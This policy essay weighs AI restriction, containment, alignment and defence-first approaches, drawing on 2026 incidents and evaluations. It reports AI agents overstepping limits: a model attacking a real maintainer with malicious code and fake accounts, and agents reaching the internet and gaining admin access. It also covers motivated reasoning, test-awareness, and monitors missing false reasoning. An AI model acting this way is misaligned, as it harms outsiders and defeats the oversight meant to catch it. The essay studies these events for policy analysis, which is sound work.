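In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for a partial restriction in which governments keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states while the great powers continue to develop it. States would track advanced chips, stop smuggling, and protect the parameters of the most powerful models from theft. They reject a voluntary halt among the great powers because armies want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and nobody could verify that others had stopped.

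Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and in critical infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than spreading an engineered germ, and the software that runs power grids or water systems can go years or even decades without security updates. If defence is that slow, limiting the spread of AI gives defenders time to catch up. AISI likewise describes the open-weight lag as "preparation time". But slow defence also limits what a short delay can achieve, since a water company that has not updated its software in ten years is unlikely to do so in the next six months.

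Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example of how a delay has been used. In April 2026 the company gave a model called Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had separately reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

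The backlog kept growing. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers and knew of 629 patches. In the harsher *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, just 15 more than in early September.

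Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but points out that the public figures exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, which may well be the larger part. Anthropic says that business customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times the number of open-source patches it knew of in November. It says they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. This suggests that a delay helps organisations with the staff to use it, and that the number of people available to write and check patches can matter more than exclusive access to the best model.

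Users also stay vulnerable after a patch is written, until the update reaches them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. A longer delay is therefore worth less than it seems if attackers can find the flaws by studying the fixes, and worth more if updates reach users quickly.

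### Complacency and displacement

A restriction can also lead hospitals and banks to put off improving their security because they believe it protects them. They would then be no better prepared when it ends. In the decision rule, this would lower b and might make it negative.

The open-source figures suggest overload more than complacency, since maintainers were asking for time to write patches. But those maintainers had received reports of specific flaws. Organisations outside the project had received no such reports, so complacency is more likely there. Security researchers partly address this problem by limiting how long they keep flaws secret. By convention, they publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A restriction on AI with a fixed end date could put similar pressure on defenders, but attackers would also know how long to wait.

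The other objection is that work moves to whoever is not restricted. Interconnects argues that while American companies spend months testing a model before release, Chinese developers use that time to improve their own results. Axios reports that Chinese companies were pressing ahead while some American ones slowed their releases. A company can lose customers by releasing more slowly, but it is less clear that this helps its rivals build better models. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is partly distilled, meaning that its makers trained it on a stronger model's answers. If so, holding back a strong model also keeps imitators from training on its answers.

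Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, also restricted its model at first. It gave access only to selected security partners and delayed publishing the parameters while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay was short, since Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by October. Still, someone who expects all the work to move to the least careful developer would not have predicted that a company that benefits from American caution would be cautious itself, even briefly.

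## Whether the alternatives avoid the causes of containment's failure

The companies that gave up containment would have to do much of the work in any alternative to restriction. Containment failed for four main reasons: the companies were competing, AI with access to the outside world was more useful than isolated AI, the companies left security holes around dangerous tests, and they were slow to notice what their models were doing.

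A replacement for containment should be designed to remove these causes or to work despite them. A plan that does neither might still succeed, since the failure of voluntary isolation is only weak evidence about other methods. But it is inconsistent to argue that competition will weaken any restriction and then assume that it will not weaken an expensive safety method.

### Alignment in the AISI investigation

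Some of the best evidence about alignment comes from an accident at the UK's AI Security Institute. During a hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

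Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers work at AISI and shared findings with Anthropic during the investigation.

On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary while another program made up the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

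After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside its task. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

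Lack of information therefore doesn't explain the attack. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Another was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Every faulty reason the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favours models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. They call the evidence for this cause indirect because they lacked detailed information about how the developers trained the models.

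This kind of reasoning also makes monitoring harder. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions sound acceptable.

### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. In each one, a model was stuck on a hacking exercise with a clearly specified target, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last three Anthropic models in the table are newer than Mythos 5.

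| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |

Anthropic's rate fell sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's rose with each model. The newer Anthropic models also became better at recognising tests, which makes the fall less encouraging. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in ordinary use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports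 that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to better alignment.

A separate assessment by Anthropic adds to the doubt. According to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's test, the same change of model cut the measured rate by a factor of 200. The tests measured different things, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test.

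OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning, in 89% of its runs, that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might be more careful if it thought the victims were real, although its instructions ruled out these attacks either way. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because when that model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

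Competition and poor monitoring threaten alignment as well as containment. Developers want models that finish difficult tasks, and training for persistence may encourage the reasoning that AISI found. Outside testers depend on developers' cooperation, and Anthropic withheld its latest Claude model from UK pre-release testing.

Anthropic also holds a pause to a higher standard of proof than alignment. Its chief executive would support a pause only if every country's compliance could be verified. The company nevertheless keeps building models that nobody can verify are aligned, and the case against pausing unilaterally doesn't make their alignment any more certain.

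### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response to its own incident relied on both better alignment and tighter containment. Besides training its models to stop safely, OpenAI announced changes in August that mostly limited what models could do or made it easier to stop them:

- It built network controls meant to ensure that one compromised service does not, by itself, let a model reach the internet. It also began using its own models to test these barriers with simulated attacks.
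- It required monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. For models in the Astra class, the requirement covers all use of tools.
- Automatic alerts now call in researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
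- It made clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

The company also accepted some delay. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and that in mid-August a significant number of Astra and hacking-related projects were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard.

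The 30-minute rule would probably have been fast enough in July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and spread through several groups of the company's servers on 12 July. The alert is the weaker point, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best when that reasoning openly states what the model is doing, as it often did in July. If models increasingly and wrongly conclude that their targets are fake, the monitor may find nothing to report.

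These changes are evidence that a leading company will give up some speed after a serious and public failure. They don't show that it will keep doing so, because OpenAI wrote the rules and can relax them once the embarrassment fades. They also make it harder to present alignment as a replacement for containment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) studies a failure of alignment, but it also supports containment, saying that AISI's own test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

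### A pivotal act under the same pressures

A pivotal act would end the competition if it worked, which is its main attraction. Until then, as Critch warned, the team planning it might feel pressure to act before it knew its AI was aligned, and every month spent checking would use up part of its lead.

The AI would also need far more access than the agents of 2026 had. It can't stop every other project on Earth from a sealed computer, and each limit on its access makes it less likely to succeed.

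Security would also matter more for a team planning a pivotal act, which would have to protect its AI from spies while keeping the AI from gaining unauthorized access to the team's own computers. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters without trying to take over the company.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. In 2026 much of the evidence about what went wrong came from outside the developers, including from Hugging Face's staff, reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, and AISI. A team hiding its plans from rivals and governments could hardly give such outsiders access. It would have to rely on its own monitoring, which might miss problems, as when OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks without understanding them.

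Testing is the most serious problem. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and resembled the real task, they would be strong evidence that it makes such an attempt less than about 1% of the time, since a model with a 1% rate would have only a 5% chance of making none in 300 runs (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Yudkowsky would accept much worse odds from an AI performing a pivotal act.

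The team could not test an AI on shutting down the world's AI projects without actually shutting them down, so it would have to rely on simulations or smaller tasks. A capable AI might recognise a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did, and a smaller task would not show how the AI would behave with enough power to shut down those projects. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve these problems.

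Yudkowsky judges the plan strictly because he doubts anyone can align such an AI in time. Wentworth is less even-handed. He judges governments by their record on gain-of-function research but cites no record for a unilateral act. No company has ever kept such a powerful system secure, secret and aligned at the same time.

### The dispute over Hugging Face's defence

A defence-first policy focuses on withstanding AI-enabled harm instead of limiting access to AI. Its supporters often cite Hugging Face, which used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after commercial models refused to help. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds that running GLM-5.2 on its own computers let Hugging Face keep the attackers' data inside the company.

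In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, a security executive at Noma Security, said that no leading AI company offered legitimate investigators a verified way around its filters. This claim seems too strong, because OpenAI has a programme for trusted security users.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, shared posts saying that the open model GLM-5.2 had made a "heroic stand". Scott Alexander strongly disputes this on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that OpenAI's agents achieved all their goals and left, and that GLM-5.2 then read the records and explained some technical details but failed to identify the attacker. He adds that Hugging Face benefits when open-weight models look good, and that OpenAI also preferred a story about a successful defence.

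Alexander is right about GLM-5.2 but perhaps too harsh on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the agent, so Hugging Face's staff and security systems may deserve some credit for ending the attack. GLM-5.2 helped the staff find out what had happened, which is a useful part of defence because a company can't repair damage it doesn't know about, but there is no evidence that the model kept an attacker out.

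The case therefore supports giving investigators reliable access to capable models. It is poor evidence that open-weight models would protect everyone else, partly because Hugging Face had unusual expertise and hardware. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small company without expensive chips could do the same with a smaller model, or would be helpless.

### Attacks that good practice would stop

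Broader evidence comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November 2026 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne blamed old flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale. He also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand the month before. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

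Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency concluded good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

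This is the best support for defence-first policy. Organisations can install updates and control who has access to their systems without a treaty, and these measures work whichever country's AI the attacker uses. Schneier's claim that defenders need the best models is weaker for these attacks, because much of the remedy is ordinary maintenance.

The finding also shows how poor security and inconvenience can undermine defence, since the victims hadn't followed old advice. Security updates interrupt work and cost money, much as isolation did for AI developers. Someone who says companies will never accept the inconvenience of containing their models needs to explain why hospitals and small businesses would accept the inconvenience of protecting themselves. One possible reason is that an organisation gets much of the benefit of securing its own computers, whereas a developer that isolates its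 models mostly protects other people.

Stopping "nearly all" attacks may also not be enough when attackers can easily make many attempts. Suppose good practice stops 99% of attacks, and an attacker tries each of 100 organisations once. The attacker then has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99^100). Society can tolerate that if each break-in does limited damage, but not if a single one could be catastrophic.

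Schneier applies a stricter standard to controls than to defence. He calls controls futile because determined attackers will get around them. Attackers will also get past some defences, yet he still thinks defence is worth improving. He could answer that controls hamper defenders, while better security helps them even when it is imperfect. That is a good objection to filters that refuse to help investigators, but a much weaker one to a limit on training new models.

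The November finding also covers only the attacks the agency had seen, which relied on known weaknesses. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, so installing every available update would not have fixed them. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, though the agency thinks they can still do a lot with it. By December the agency was describing a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in the best models changes the risk for all organisations.

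### Recovering from a loss of control

Defenders also have to deal with AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, as the July agents did. They have to detect such a system, stop it and repair the damage. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long detection takes.

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the alert that led to their discovery came almost eight weeks later, on 19 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search of test records missed a group that had also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while preparing records for METR, and found an incident from January, a longer delay than OpenAI's. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the agents after detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July.

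Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the company found no other incident as serious as the four it already knew about. This suggests that AI can help people investigate on a scale they could not manage alone. But the models being checked were also Claude models, so the reviewer might have accepted some of the same excuses they did.

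Stopping the agents was easier than finding them. They ran on computers their developers controlled, so staff could end the tests and block access to the model. That would not work if an AI had copied itself to other people's machines, or if an attacker were running an open-weight model. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon. Resilience against such a system would depend much more on whether cloud companies and governments could find the computers it was using and switch them off, which is itself a kind of restriction.

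### The plans that need restriction anyway

A team planning a pivotal act needs a lead, which it could lose if rivals steal the AI or buy enough chips to catch up. It would benefit from export controls and strict limits on who can access the model. The AI Futures Project's plan for sabotaging a rival country's AI projects is also meant to protect a lead, and Alexander warns that it could end in a world war. Anyone who rejects a treaty as too difficult should count that danger among the risks of acting alone.

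Defenders need restrictions mainly to gain time. The NCSC's account suggests that restrictions could target the illegal resale of commercial models or the release of cheap open ones. Resale would be easier to stop, because the companies that run commercial models can close accounts.

Alignment researchers need time as well, and they may need limits on careless competitors. Alexander recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to delay a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, when even six months might achieve a lot. He thinks that time has come. In the AI Futures Project's preferred plan, the leading countries agree to slow down, use AI to work on alignment, and build superintelligence carefully over a decade or two. He admits that waiting another year would always provide better AI to help with the research. But he expects an agreement to take a long time to arrange,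 so he wants governments to start before they are certain they need one.
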